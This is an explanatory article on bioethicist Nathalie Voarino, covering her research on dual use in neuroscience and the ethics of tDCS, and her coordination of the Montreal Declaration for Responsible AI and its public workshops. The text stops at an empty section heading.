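# Nathalie Voarino: bioethicist and scientific coordinator of the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

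## Training in bioethics and early research on brain stimulation

Nathalie Voarino is a bioethicist who trained at Université de Montréal and was scientific coordinator of the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten ethical principles for AI that the university unveiled on 4 December 2018. She came to AI from neuroscience. After a first degree in biology in France, she entered the university's bioethics programme in 2013, completed a master's thesis in 2015 and published a paper on the ethics of electrical brain stimulation in January 2017. She coordinated the Declaration in 2017 and 2018 as a doctoral candidate, and her doctoral and later work deals with AI in health. She also helped coordinate a project on research ethics in the arts and is the first author of a 2019 review article from that project.

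Bioethics is the study of moral questions raised by medicine, health policy and the life sciences. The Bioethics Programme at Université de Montréal is part of the Department of Social and Preventive Medicine in the School of Public Health. Its courses cover research ethics, clinical ethics, health policy, public health, and the beginning and end of life. Bryn Williams-Jones directed the programme from 2010 to 2022. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), the students who finished a master's with him in 2015 wrote about patients' exposure to radiation, the pay of psychiatrists, and the treatment of children with epilepsy in Quebec schools. In *Building Ethics Tools for Research-Creation* (2019), he describes bioethics as an opportunity to make tools that help people with the decisions they face at work.

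### From neuroscience to bioethics

Voarino describes her studies in the foreword to her master's thesis, *Le concept de double-usage de la recherche* (2015). She took a *licence* (the French three-year degree) in biology, specialising in neuroscience, at the science faculty in Aix-Marseille. There she began to wonder how people would use the findings she was learning about, including studies of the "homosexual brain" and of the brain's role in economic decisions. She joined the bioethics programme because she was worried about the secondary use of neuroscience results and how quickly some of them were becoming applications.

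In 2014 she also became a research assistant in the traumatic brain injury laboratory at Hôpital Sacré-Cœur de Montréal. She wanted to know the technologies she was writing about, and in this job she could use two of them. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak electric current through the scalp to alter brain activity, while transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a magnetic field. In May 2015 she and a doctoral student from the laboratory ran a public workshop on the ethics of tDCS.

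The thesis is dated July 2015 on its title page, but Williams-Jones lists it under September 2015, with himself as director. Voarino is not among the nineteen doctoral students on his list.

Her subject was "dual use", a term that usually refers to research with both civilian and military applications. The standard example is nuclear physics, which led to both radiotherapy and the atomic bomb. Work on dangerous viruses later revived the debate, because the same results can help people prepare for a pandemic or build a weapon. Restricting such research limits academic freedom and the useful knowledge it can produce, but leaving it unrestricted puts public health and security at risk. Voarino had already proposed widening the term in a short commentary, *Reconsidering the concept of 'dual-use' in the context of neuroscience research* (2014), citing neuromarketing and neuroenhancement as other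 possible misuses.

The thesis develops the second example. Voarino defines neuroenhancement by the user's aim, as the use of a technology outside the clinic or laboratory to improve mental performance, whether or not the technology works. She can therefore discuss the risks of devices without first settling which ones work. She treats neuroenhancement as a misuse of neuroscience research, which allows her to apply the precautionary approach already used in dual-use debates. She calls for governance that starts before the devices are widely used, with responsibility shared among many parties.

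The weak point is the word "misuse". Using virology for military ends is plainly dangerous and a departure from its medical purpose. A student who puts electrodes on her head before an exam also departs from the medical purpose, but the dispute is about whether doing so is harmful.

Voarino's choice to study transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) rather than deep brain stimulation was easier to defend. Deep brain stimulation requires surgery, costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause permanent neurological damage, so healthy people are unlikely to take it up. Companies were already selling tDCS devices online.

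### The 2017 paper on memory enhancement

The paper that followed, *tDCS for Memory Enhancement* (Voarino, Dubljević and Racine, 2017), treats the question of harm more cautiously. It examines which ethical worries about the technique are supported by evidence. Voarino is the first author, and the corresponding authors are Veljko Dubljević, then at North Carolina State University, and Eric Racine, of the Institut de recherches cliniques de Montréal. Racine and his neuroethics unit had already given Voarino comments on her thesis.

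In tDCS, current enters the head at one electrode, crosses the scalp, skull and brain, and leaves at another. Neurons under the anode become easier to excite and those under the cathode harder, mainly because the current shifts the resting voltage across the cell membrane. These effects last up to an hour. Stimulation may also raise the concentration of chemical messengers and growth factors between neurons. In laboratories, healthy people had shown gains in working memory, which holds information for immediate use, and in declarative memory, which stores facts and events, when the stimulation came at particular periods of sleep. When the paper appeared, a battery-powered device cost about 80 dollars online, YouTube tutorials explained how to make one at home, and no official guidelines covered private use.

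Regulators in this situation have to speculate to some extent, because waiting for proof of harm defeats the purpose of prevention. But attention to remote problems takes time away from more immediate ones. The 2017 paper applies a framework that Racine and colleagues published in 2014 to address this difficulty. The analyst first writes down the factual assumptions behind each ethical worry and how heavily the worry depends on them. The analyst then checks those assumptions against research from other disciplines, and finally considers the values and norms involved more broadly.

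Neuroethicists had settled on four groups of concerns about tDCS: safety, autonomy, justice and authenticity (whether changes to memory or personality threaten a person's identity, or human nature in general). Voarino and colleagues split these into narrower concerns and identified seven assumptions behind them.

| Concern | Assumptions on which it depends |
|---|---|
| Safety | Long-term or unknown side effects; real benefits to weigh against them; potential for misuse |
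| Autonomy: social pressure to use tDCS | Widespread use; social acceptance |
| Autonomy: a requirement to use tDCS | Widespread use in a particular setting; social acceptance; efficacy |
| Autonomy: breach of informed consent | Whether users have clear and complete information on risks and benefits |
| Justice: unequal access | Efficacy; widespread use |
| Justice: unfair advantage | Efficacy; widespread use; ideological stance |
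| Authenticity of the individual | Efficacy; ideological stance |
| Authenticity of the species | Efficacy; ideological stance; widespread use |

"Ideological stance" refers to the disagreement between biolibertarians, who think enhancement is justified, and bioconservatives, who do not. This assumption differs in kind from the other six. Surveys can measure how many people use tDCS, and experiments can test whether it works, but neither can determine whether a better memory obtained through electrical stimulation is deserved. The scientific literature can therefore only partly resolve questions of unfair advantage and authenticity.

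The three concerns about autonomy illustrate the method best because the conclusions about them differ so much. One concern is social pressure to use tDCS, which people will feel only if a majority around them uses it, or if a very successful minority does. There was little evidence of how many people used it. The number of neuroscience studies with tDCS rose from fewer than 50 in 2006 to 250 in 2013, but research activity is a poor measure of private use. One manufacturer, foc.us, had sold 3,000 units in May 2013. Voarino and colleagues cite an estimate, based on online forums and the availability of devices, that thousands of people had tried tDCS once and perhaps several hundred had kept using it. Use at this level might create pressure within a small competitive group, but it is far too low to put pressure on students or employees in general.

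However popular tDCS becomes, employers, armies and parents are unlikely to require it if it does not work or if everyone knows it to be dangerous. The concern about compulsory use therefore depends on whether it works in ordinary life. The authors found the evidence for this weak, because laboratory tasks differ from real ones, the participants are volunteers, and results vary with motivation, effort and the individual brain. In a 2015 experiment by Steenbergen and colleagues, a commercial device that its maker advertised as improving working memory made it worse.

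The concern about informed consent does not depend on whether the devices sell widely or work, because it arises as soon as one person buys a device without adequate information. Adequate information did not exist at the time, since researchers had not established the long-term risks, the benefits for healthy users or the right settings for home use. The usual label, "non-invasive", also suggested a degree of safety that nobody had demonstrated, and some writers proposed "minimally invasive" or plain "brain stimulation" instead. Voarino and colleagues concluded that a truly informed choice was impossible at that time, even for someone who had deliberately decided to take the risk. They describe only this concern, among the assumptions they tested, as confirmed.

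Safety was harder to judge, since the record from supervised research was good. A 2016 review by Bikson and colleagues found no serious adverse effects across 33,000 sessions and more than 1,000 people who had received repeated stimulation. The usual complaints were headaches, burning sensations and fatigue. However, there were rare reports of fainting, brief respiratory arrest and seizure, including a seizure in a child. Stimulation might also impair some mental abilities while improving others. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh found in 2013 that stimulating one brain region helped people learn a numerical task faster but did not help them perform it automatically, while stimulating another region had the opposite effect. Few studies had examined daily use over months or years, or interactions with medication.

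There was less evidence to support the fear that home users would be reckless. In a 2015 study, Anita Jwa found that users knew the basic safety rules, read the scientific literature and wanted expert guidelines. Voarino and colleagues pointed out that this was the only study of its kind, that its convenience sample was mostly adults, and that adolescents might behave differently. They judged that competent adults would probably not misuse tDCS if they had official guidance.

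Safety and consent came out as the most realistic concerns because people were already using the devices, and the health risks remained unknown or poorly defined. Missing evidence about long-term harm supports the concern about safety, while missing evidence about efficacy weakens the concerns about justice and authenticity. This difference is defensible, though it may seem inconsistent, because unequal access to a device that does nothing wrongs nobody, whereas users are already exposed to any unknown risk. Doubts about efficacy also strengthen the concern about safety, since the smaller the benefit, the less risk is acceptable.

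Later research has deepened those doubts. In 2017 Jared Medina and Samuel Cason analysed the statistical results of published tDCS studies of cognition and working memory in healthy people, and found no evidence of a real effect. In 2019 Giulia Galli and colleagues pooled experiments on long-term memory for events and found average effects close to zero.

The paper proposes modest remedies, namely that sellers and researchers give clear and complete information about risks, and that public education and warnings reach people who build their own devices. This position is narrower and better supported than that of the thesis, which treated neuroenhancement itself as a misuse of research. The paper also concludes that ethical discussion of tDCS and memory "sometimes involves undue speculation", a criticism of its authors' own field.

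### Responsible conduct in research-creation

Voarino's other line of work in these years concerned responsible conduct in research-creation, a field in which academics produce art, design or other creative work as part of their research. They must meet both academic and creative standards, which sometimes differ on what counts as excellent work. Universities still expect them to follow the same rules on responsible conduct as other researchers, such as those on conflicts of interest. Very little was known about how they coped with these rules, according to *A toolbox for promoting responsible conduct in research-creation*, published in University Affairs.

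In 2016, Williams-Jones obtained a grant from the Quebec Research Fund to study responsible conduct in research-creation. *La conduite responsable en recherche-création* (Williams-Jones, Lapointe and Gauthier, 2021), the project's summary for the funder, lists Williams-Jones as principal investigator and Lapointe and Gauthier as co-investigators. Voarino contributed to the scholarly work and also helped run the project. St.Hilaire's *Who Should Care About Responsible Conduct of Research in Research-Creation?* lists her and Marie-Christine Roy as its coordinators. The project ran from 2016 to 2018, overlapping with work on the Montreal Declaration.

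The team used five methods, including an international online survey and a scoping review, which maps what a body of literature contains and where its gaps are. Voarino was first author of the review, *Mapping responsible conduct in the uncharted field of research-creation* (2019), with nine co-authors including Couture and Williams-Jones. She and her colleagues searched the academic literature for problems of responsible conduct specific to research-creation. They also asked how the nature of the field changes the way people understand and practise responsible conduct, and which recommendations in the literature could help.

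The project also produced a toolbox for practical use, in French and English. Noury, Cloutier and Roy wrote it, and the credits list Voarino under coordination.

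## Coordinating the Montreal Declaration, 2017–2018

Work on the Montreal Declaration began at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which Université de Montréal and the Quebec Research Fund held at Montreal's convention centre on 2 and 3 November 2017. On the closing day the organisers presented a short preliminary declaration and opened it to public revision. In this process, which they called "co-construction", experts supplied a first text, and citizens, professionals and other stakeholders then helped refine its principles and draft recommendations.

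### The preliminary text and the case for consulting the public

A committee of nine wrote the preliminary version. Its members included the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who initiated the project, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning. Voarino was not on the committee. The draft listed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Each had a principle stating what people should do, such as increase well-being or respect autonomy. The committee deliberately kept the wording simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret it and fill the gaps.

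Other groups had already published principles for AI. A three-day conference at Asilomar in 2017 produced 23 principles, which more than 1,200 researchers signed. In *Démarche et méthodologie*, Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) defend a slower process. They argue that questions of public ethics force a choice between legitimate interests, and that this choice belongs to everyone in a democratic society. For example, a medical application might treat serious illnesses better by using personal data that patients never agreed to share. Experts can estimate the medical benefit, but they can't determine from their expertise how much consent should count against it.

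Dilhac and Abrassart also answer the objection that the public knows too little about AI to judge it. They cite the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who showed that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three people is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Workshop participants talk to each other, so they do not judge independently. Dilhac and Abrassart accept this because well-run discussion should make each participant more competent, and they make up for the small groups by holding many sessions.

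This is a sensible compromise, but Condorcet's theorem no longer guarantees anything about the outcome. All the groups started from the same preliminary principles, so a bias in that text could affect all of them. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is doubtful when people disagree about how to weigh consent against health.

The design required participants from varied backgrounds, reliable information before the discussion, moderation to counter bias, and repetition in many small groups. Men and women attended in nearly equal numbers, but a large majority had post-secondary education. The ethicists' task was to secure good conditions for discussion, clarify the issues and tell participants which arguments were mistaken or biased. Dilhac and Abrassart call this role modest, but it still carries some influence, since philosophers disagree about which moral arguments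 are mistaken.

### How a workshop ran

The workshops began with about thirty students at a winter school on 16–18 February 2018. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists eight citizen cafés in public libraries between 3 March and 27 April. Full-day workshops took place at the Société des arts technologiques (SAT) in Montreal on 13 March and at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City on 6 April. Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran shorter and freer discussions outside the libraries. One, at the Maison d'Haïti, brought together secondary-school pupils and pensioners.

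A citizen café lasted about three hours. It opened with half an hour on what AI is, which ethical issues it raises and how the session would work. Participants then split into three or four tables, each with a facilitator and a theme. Dilhac and Abrassart give six to ten people per table, while the Montréal Declaration website gives five to eight. Participants stayed at one table, instead of moving between tables as in the usual "world café" format, so they could discuss its theme in more depth.

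Participants at each table spent an hour on a prospective scenario, a short story set in Quebec in 2025, and identified the ethical issues in it. They then wrote the headline and opening paragraph of a 2020 newspaper announcing a measure that Quebec had taken in response. At the end, the facilitators summarised the results for the whole room. The full-day workshops followed the same process with more experts and organisations. Participants identified issues in the morning and drafted recommendations for 2018–2020 in the afternoon, such as professional codes, certification labels or research programmes. Working backwards from 2025 is a strategic foresight technique that helps people think about future problems and decide what to do about them now.

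The team wrote eighteen scenarios for the winter workshops, on health, education, work, smart cities, and justice and policing. In one, Montreal has put barriers along several main roads so that self-driving cars can travel at 50 km/h. Cyclists protest by throwing themselves in front of the cars, which are set to protect people outside the vehicle. A man has secretly changed the setting on his wife's car so that it protects her first, and the car severely injures a protester.

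Eight citizens discussed the self-driving car scenario in a Montreal library. They wrote questions on sticky notes, sorted them by principle and, after about 45 minutes of discussion, voted for the most important issues with coloured stickers. They chose hacking, social exclusion and the loss of free movement. Their newspaper story announced courses on autonomous transport in public libraries. Dilhac and Abrassart praise the choice of issues as original because most debate about self-driving cars concerns responsibility for accidents. But the team had written the scenario to start a discussion about sharing the street, so the choice partly reflects the material the participants received.

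### From the June report to the ten principles

The team presented its first results on 14 June 2018. The *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes* (Déclaration de Montréal, 2018) reported about fifteen workshops over three months with more than 500 participants, and described the results as provisional. Dilhac and Abrassart give the same totals for the whole period from February to October, although the team held further events in the autumn. The final number of participants is therefore unclear.

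Several of the autumn events were for particular professions. On 25 September people from publishing, music, film and other arts discussed AI in their field, and on 17 October about fifty elected officials and employees of trade unions discussed its effects on work. The team also held a workshop in Paris on 9 October. On 18 October Voarino presented the results of the deliberations at a meeting for young researchers organised by ACFAS, a French-language learned society. Voarino, Abrassart and Vézy write in the final report's section on the autumn activities that these events contributed to the policy recommendations. Some proposals repeated those from the winter, and others were new.

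The university unveiled the finished Declaration at the SAT on 4 December 2018. Its announcement, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), described the principles as the result of more than a year of work and consultation. The Declaration divides each principle into four to ten more specific rules and uses "AI system" (AIS) to mean any computing system that uses AI.

| Principle (2018) | Central requirement | Related value in the 2017 text |
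|---|---|---|
| Well-being | AI systems must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow | Well-being |
| Respect for autonomy | They must respect people's autonomy and increase their control over their lives | Autonomy |
| Protection of privacy and intimacy | People must have protection from intrusion and data collection | Privacy |
| Solidarity | AI must be compatible with bonds between people and generations | None |
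| Democratic participation | Systems must be intelligible, justifiable, accessible and open to public control | Democracy |
| Equity | AI must contribute to a just and equitable society | Justice |
| Diversity inclusion | AI must not reduce social and cultural diversity or restrict ways of life | Justice |
| Prudence | Developers must anticipate harmful consequences and act to avoid them | None |
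| Responsibility | AI must not lessen human responsibility for decisions | Responsibility |
| Sustainable development | AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability | None |

Many of the changes follow the June report, which had suggested dividing justice into diversity and equity because participants had raised discrimination and the distribution of benefits as separate problems. The report had also suggested principles of prudence and transparency and raised the environment as a new issue. Transparency did not become a separate principle, but the rules on intelligible and justifiable decisions appear under democratic participation. Knowledge is no longer a separate value, and digital literacy now comes under autonomy. Solidarity was not among the new principles the report suggested.

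The drafters used the results of the consultation, but they also wanted to cover the most pressing issues, balance the values and keep the list coherent. They had no formula for doing this, and Dilhac and Abrassart do not present the final list of principles as a record of what the tables decided. The principles are not in order of importance, and the scope of one generally sets the limits of another.

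Under the Declaration's principle of responsibility, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. It is not reasonable, however, to blame the people who developed or used a reliable system for harm it causes when used as intended. The two rules are compatible, since a person can be responsible for a decision without deserving blame for its outcome, but they do not settle who should compensate the victim.

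The principle of prudence addresses the subject of Voarino's master's thesis. It calls for ways to deal with the "double use" of AI research, which can be beneficial or harmful, and for limits on public access to an algorithm when its misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety. The credits do not attribute individual passages, so they do not show whether she contributed to this one.

### Voarino's role in the team

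Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart were the project's scientific co-directors. Dilhac, who held a research chair in public ethics and political theory, led the committee that developed the Declaration. Abrassart, a professor of design, led the public deliberations. He also co-directed the Lab Ville Prospective, the university laboratory that had developed the co-design method used in the full-day workshops. Dilhac and Abrassart led the analysis and recommendations with Pascale Lehoux, a professor of public health.

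Voarino was the Declaration's scientific coordinator. The website lists her in the management team with three staff from the vice-rectors' offices. One of them, Anne-Marie Savoie, coordinated the Declaration's work as a whole and handled partnerships and communications. Voarino also belonged to the working groups on public deliberation and on analysis and recommendations. The website does not list her in the fourteen-member "scientific team", which consists mostly of professors.

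As well as coordinating the project, Voarino helped write the Declaration. The credits printed with it name eighteen people in the writing team, and she is the only doctoral student among them. She was also one of the nine people who wrote both the winter scenarios used to start the discussions and the June report, in which they interpreted what participants said about those scenarios.

Her position in the credits also rose during the year. The June report lists Dilhac and Abrassart as its directors and credits Voarino with scientific coordination, "assisted by" Camille Vézy, a doctoral student in communication. The full report in December lists Voarino as one of its three directors, with Dilhac and Abrassart, and credits Vézy with collaboration on its contents. Vézy also helped write the scenarios, the June report and the part on the autumn activities, where Voarino's name comes first.

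The credits are not entirely consistent. *Démarche et méthodologie*, which Dilhac and Abrassart wrote without Voarino, leaves her out of its list of the management team but includes her in the teams for co-construction and for research and analysis. Together, the lists show that she coordinated the scientific work, co-wrote parts of it and co-directed the final report, but not how much of the text she wrote or what she decided. Neither the website's account of the project nor *Démarche et méthodologie* explains how she got the post.

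### The Declaration since 2018

The Declaration has continued to gain signatories. In November 2021 it had been signed by 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations and was available in nine languages, according to slides by Abitbol (2021). The website now offers it in ten languages, and the Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists 306 organisations, including the City of Montreal, McGill University, Quebec's financial regulator, companies and professional bodies. Signing is voluntary and does not in itself show that an organisation has changed its practices. In December 2022 the Montréal Declaration (2022) published a report on four years of activities based on or inspired by its principles, after consulting the authors, partners and signatory organisations. Project notices from 2023 describe a play about responsible AI at Théâtre Duceppe and a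 project on access to AI for people with disabilities, which received $13,276. Bretel (2024) draws on the Declaration's principle of responsibility in a report on what responsibility should mean in AI governance.

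## The reports on the public deliberations

Voarino was scientific coordinator of the provisional report on the consultation, dated June 2018, and a co-director of the full report of December 2018. She is listed first among the three writers of the full report's Part 4, *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), where two doctoral students, Loubna Mekki Berrada and Vincent Mai, appear under "collaboration". For the December report as a whole, *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*, the university's repository lists Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino (2018) as authors and Vézy and three others as contributors.

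*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites the Declaration with its eighteen authors in alphabetical order, so Voarino's place at the end does not show how much she contributed. The proposals in the reports came from the participants, and Voarino and her colleagues selected, sorted and interpreted them.

### Who took part in the winter workshops

Participants in the winter workshops sat at 45 tables: twelve on health, eleven on smart cities and connected objects, nine on education, eight on the courts and predictive policing, and five on work. University faculties and research centres helped the team reach people who develop or use AI. Recruitment by libraries in their own neighbourhoods was the most effective way to reach the general public.

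According to Déclaration de Montréal, most participants were between 19 and 34. The breakdown by sex covers only 227 people, fewer than half of the 500 or more who attended, so the published profile may not represent the others.

The June report often uses "citizens" for everyone who attended, including experts. One of the five tables on work consisted of nearly ten researchers and specialists, some of whom studied changes in employment, and one citizen, who had already been to a library workshop. The report counts that table's proposals among those of "the citizens". Seven of the eighteen people who wrote the Declaration, including Dilhac, are also listed as workshop participants.

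Experts can be overconfident, especially when they predict the future of their own field. The team mixed the groups because, according to the June report, taking part as citizens reduces both this bias and the authority that experts' knowledge gives them. This may work for a computer scientist discussing schools, but it is less convincing for someone who helped write the text under discussion. The published counts do not separate expert tables from library tables, so readers cannot check whether participants at the two wanted different things.

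### How the team recorded and analysed the discussions

Students and professionals led the discussion at each table and took notes. Participants at each table wrote two or three priority issues and their chosen proposals on a poster. The analysts used the posters, sticky notes and remarks the note-takers had recorded verbatim. They sorted the priority issues under the seven values of the preliminary declaration and the proposals into eleven categories, such as legal measures, training and codes of ethics.

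The analysts gave an issue one point for each table that had agreed on it, however many people sat there. The report labels quotations from a whole table with its place, date and scenario, and attributes the others to "a participant", so readers can tell a group's position from one person's remark. The analysts called their work preliminary and descriptive. In their notes on method, they do not mention a second person checking how they had sorted the material.

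The table below gives the number of tables that treated each value as a priority. The last column includes the health tables.

| Value in the 2017 text | Education (9 tables) | Courts and policing (8) | Work (5) | Smart cities (11) | All sectors (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
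| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 16 |

The June report gives a total of 21 for justice, but its figures for the five sectors add up to 23, which ties justice with well-being. The ranking means little anyway, because the analysts could place one issue under several values. Each table chose at most three issues but was counted towards 3.6 values on average. The differences between sectors are more informative. Democracy was a priority for seven of the eleven tables on smart cities but only one of the nine on education.

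### What the tables proposed

In one education scenario, the AlterEgo system measures pupils' stress and attention through wristbands and tablets, and recommends exercises to their teacher. Participants in this sector worried about the future of teachers' expertise and wanted schools to preserve several ways of learning. Four tables made seven proposals on training, including digital literacy for parents and pupils, and courses for teachers on working alongside AI. One table wanted each school to have accredited "agents of change", drawn from its teachers and psychoeducation staff, to introduce AI gradually.

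In the scenario on sentencing, a woman has hacked her partner's smart fridge so that it ignores his peanut allergy. An algorithm puts her risk of reoffending at 80% and sets a sentence of two years in prison. The judge prefers probation with a rehabilitation programme so new that the algorithm has no data on it.

Participants at one table that discussed this case wanted a human judge to hear every appeal against a computer's decision. Those at another table, who discussed a scenario about preventive arrest, wanted a human to take part in every final decision. The second demand is stronger, because a right of appeal involves a human only after the computer has decided and the defendant has objected. Participants at several tables also wanted the courts to use only open-source AI, so that defendants could examine how it had reached its conclusions.

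All five discussion tables on work prioritized justice, which they took to mean sharing the gains from AI fairly and ensuring that recruitment software does not discriminate. The expert table discussed a logistics company with 3,000 employees that might cut 1,000 jobs and change another 1,000. It proposed a permanent committee of several ministries, a $2 billion insurance fund financed by productivity gains from AI, and $10 billion over five years for digital literacy. Another table suggested that users should be able to correct biased systems, much as readers edit Wikipedia.

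Participants at the tables on smart cities proposed the most new institutions. One was a public board for connected objects, modelled on Quebec's rental housing board, which would set prices and issue certificates stating that the data belong to the buyer. The buyer could then refuse to share data with the manufacturer or an insurer without paying a penalty. Participants at one table at the February winter school proposed nationalising AI and making programmers civil servants.

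The tables agreed on 190 proposals. According to the June report's figures, 34 of the 45 tables proposed legal measures, 29 proposed training and 26 proposed new or existing oversight bodies. Only one of the nine education tables proposed an oversight body. These figures contradict the report's summary, which states that every table agreed on the broad solutions of legal measures, training for all and independent bodies to oversee AI.

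### From a workshop table to two principles

The division of justice into two principles can be traced to discussions at particular tables. On 6 April 2018, at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City, participants at one table discussed a future in which AI analyses a video of every job applicant. They asked for non-discriminatory algorithms that promote diversity, inclusion and social justice. Participants at another table, who discussed the scenario about the logistics company, asked for productivity gains to be divided fairly between social groups and between cities and regions.

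The preliminary declaration put both requests under the principle of justice, but they concern different wrongs. A company could share its profits generously and still use software that rejects job applicants with foreign names. The analysts noticed the same division at other tables, so they suggested the two principles that the final Declaration adopted.

This is good evidence that the workshops influenced the structure of the Declaration. It does not show that these two tables caused the change, since many others had raised similar concerns. The requests also became more general in the Declaration. The second table had asked for a share of productivity gains, while the equity principle mainly requires that AI contribute to a just and equitable society.

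### The autumn activities

The winter scenarios had barely touched on the environment, the media, security or the arts, and the team covered some of these subjects in the autumn. The autumn groups were much smaller, and the workshop in Paris on 9 October had 26 participants at three tables. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, gave opening talks with Dilhac and Abrassart, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction workshop in Paris*.

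The seven participants at the table on democracy discussed a scenario set during a French presidential election in 2022, in which a fake video made with AI shows the president promising to protect companies that employ undocumented workers. They proposed a red, yellow and green label for the reliability of news, open-source tools for detecting fakes, a law on net neutrality, lessons in critical thinking and an annual day on responsible AI. They wanted the labelling authority to be independent of the government, and worried that a label could give one party an advantage. Most of these measures take years to work, but an official in the scenario had a month to rescue the campaign. For that, the group could suggest only stopping the video quickly and publishing a correction.

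At the environment table, the scenario gave each person a target of four tonnes of carbon a year, and an algorithm monitored compliance through bank accounts and online purchases. When a couple who have met the target and saved money consider flying to Cuba, the system warns them that the flight would cancel out their efforts. Participants feared for privacy and freedom of choice, and thought that the rich would buy the right to pollute. They proposed an independent consumer protector and a charge that rises with each additional tonne. Their imagined newspaper story mentioned a law that made personal data public for the sake of the environment, and the workshop ended without reconciling this with their concern about privacy.

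The third table discussed a law firm whose software analyses every email, telephone call and meeting. The software reports a new lawyer for interrupting colleagues and for spending hours offline, although he had been working on paper. The ten participants agreed on six measures, including a law requiring AI decisions to be interpretable and an update of the labour code. They acknowledged that they had talked mostly about the harm AI could do at work.

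The discussion on arts and culture took place on 25 September with about eleven members of the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions. The Declaration team chose the themes. Participants mainly feared that recommendation algorithms would favour already popular works. In a brief written after the meeting, the coalition reported that 0.7% of titles accounted for 87% of listening on online music services in Canada. Participants wanted the law to set a minimum share of Canadian works in recommendations, as it already did for broadcasting. They also wanted AI companies to spend part of their revenue on cultural diversity.

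Voarino and her co-authors match each of the four ethical principles in the coalition's brief with one or two principles of the Declaration. Some pairs are close, such as cultural diversity and diversity inclusion. The match between valuing artists and equity is looser, because the coalition was concerned with a specific transfer of income from the cultural sector to technology companies.

The Montréal Declaration website gives the subject and attendance of a retreat held on 17 October with the Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec, a public-service union. Part 4 does not include the retreat among its three "key activities" and contains no results from it.

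Voarino's presentation of 18 October was part of a two-day exercise at Université de Sherbrooke, organised with the student committee of the Quebec research funds, in which eleven students and young researchers wrote policy briefs. The Declaration team supplied three problems from the winter discussions: the security of AI systems, the manipulation of information, and the choice between public, private and participatory governance. Each group had six hours to write a brief and prepare a talk. Facilitators from outside the team assisted the groups so that the team would not steer their recommendations. Voarino then represented the Declaration on the three-member jury. The prize went to the group on manipulated information, which recommended media education from primary school.

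The team printed the briefs unrevised and described the exercise as mainly educational, but one brief raised a question that the Declaration leaves open. It proposed no-fault liability for accidents involving AI built into consumer products, so that victims would be compensated without having to prove who was to blame. Participants in the winter workshops had also asked for insurance schemes. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable treats the students' calls for an independent body and for education as consistent with its own policy recommendations, but concludes that liability needs separate analysis.

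### Criticisms and replies

Neither the June report nor the part on the autumn includes an independent evaluation of the workshops. Most of the criticism comes from participants, observers and people who wrote to the team, and the team chose how to summarise it. The team invited written briefs on its website and received fifteen. Just over 80 people answered a 35-question questionnaire on the site. Almost all rejected autonomous weapons that kill people, but they disagreed about private companies. Most feared that the pursuit of profit would distort AI, while others trusted companies more than political programmes.

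Some critics asked whether writing ethical principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. Jean-Claude Ravet, editor of the magazine *Relations*, warned in his brief against treating human beings as machines and against using technology to escape responsibility. Others doubted that governments would regulate a profitable industry. The team accepted that there were historical grounds for this distrust, but asked the critics not to undermine every attempt to steer the technology.

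That reply does not answer the first objection. The introductory talks at the workshops ended by asking how society should be organised to make ethical use of intelligent machines, which assumes that society will use them. Some participants resisted that assumption. The proposals included a moratorium, and one participant remarked that "just because you can doesn't mean you should".

Another brief came from Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine, the neuroethicist who had co-written Voarino's 2017 paper. They warned that the Declaration could become technocratic instead of truly democratic. The annex summarising their brief includes no reply, but elsewhere in the June report the team says that experts should inform citizens' thinking without replacing it, and that the committees developing the recommendations should remain faithful to what the workshops proposed.

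The drafters seem to have taken this commitment seriously, since they added the principles of equity, diversity and prudence. But experts wrote the first text, analysed the discussions and drafted the final version, and participants had no vote on the result in the process the team describes. The consultation could therefore show which concerns people raised and which measures small groups could agree on, but not that the public approved the Declaration.

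The first draft also shaped what participants discussed. Each participant received a booklet with the seven principles, a glossary and examples of possible recommendations, and the tables grouped their ideas by principle. The team knew that the draft could limit discussion, so it wrote scenarios that avoided the most familiar dilemmas and invited participants to propose additions when an issue fitted none of the principles. Participants did so for security and the environment, so the draft did not confine them completely.

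The format still seems to have made a difference. Participants at several library tables and workshops had discussed a smart fridge that encourages a family to eat better, focusing mainly on data, insurers and regulation. The pupils and pensioners at the Maison d'Haïti, who discussed a short version of the same scenario more freely, talked about cooking as a way of caring for other people, and about the "touch of love" that a machine would take out of it. According to the June report, this had not come up in any of the other consultations that used the scenario.

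## Doctoral and later work on AI in health

Health was the largest theme of the winter workshops and the closest to Voarino's own training. Its twelve tables used four scenarios. One is about Soline, an 80-year-old woman who lives at home with a robot called Vigilo. Two are about Olivier, who receives predictions about his health, after which his insurer makes demands of him. In the last, an experienced hospital doctor's diagnosis partly differs from an algorithm's.

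Voarino co-wrote these scenarios, but the concerns and proposals came from the participants. Bryn Williams-Jones, who had directed her master's thesis, was one of them. The published list of participants does not show which table he was at.

### Soline and her robot

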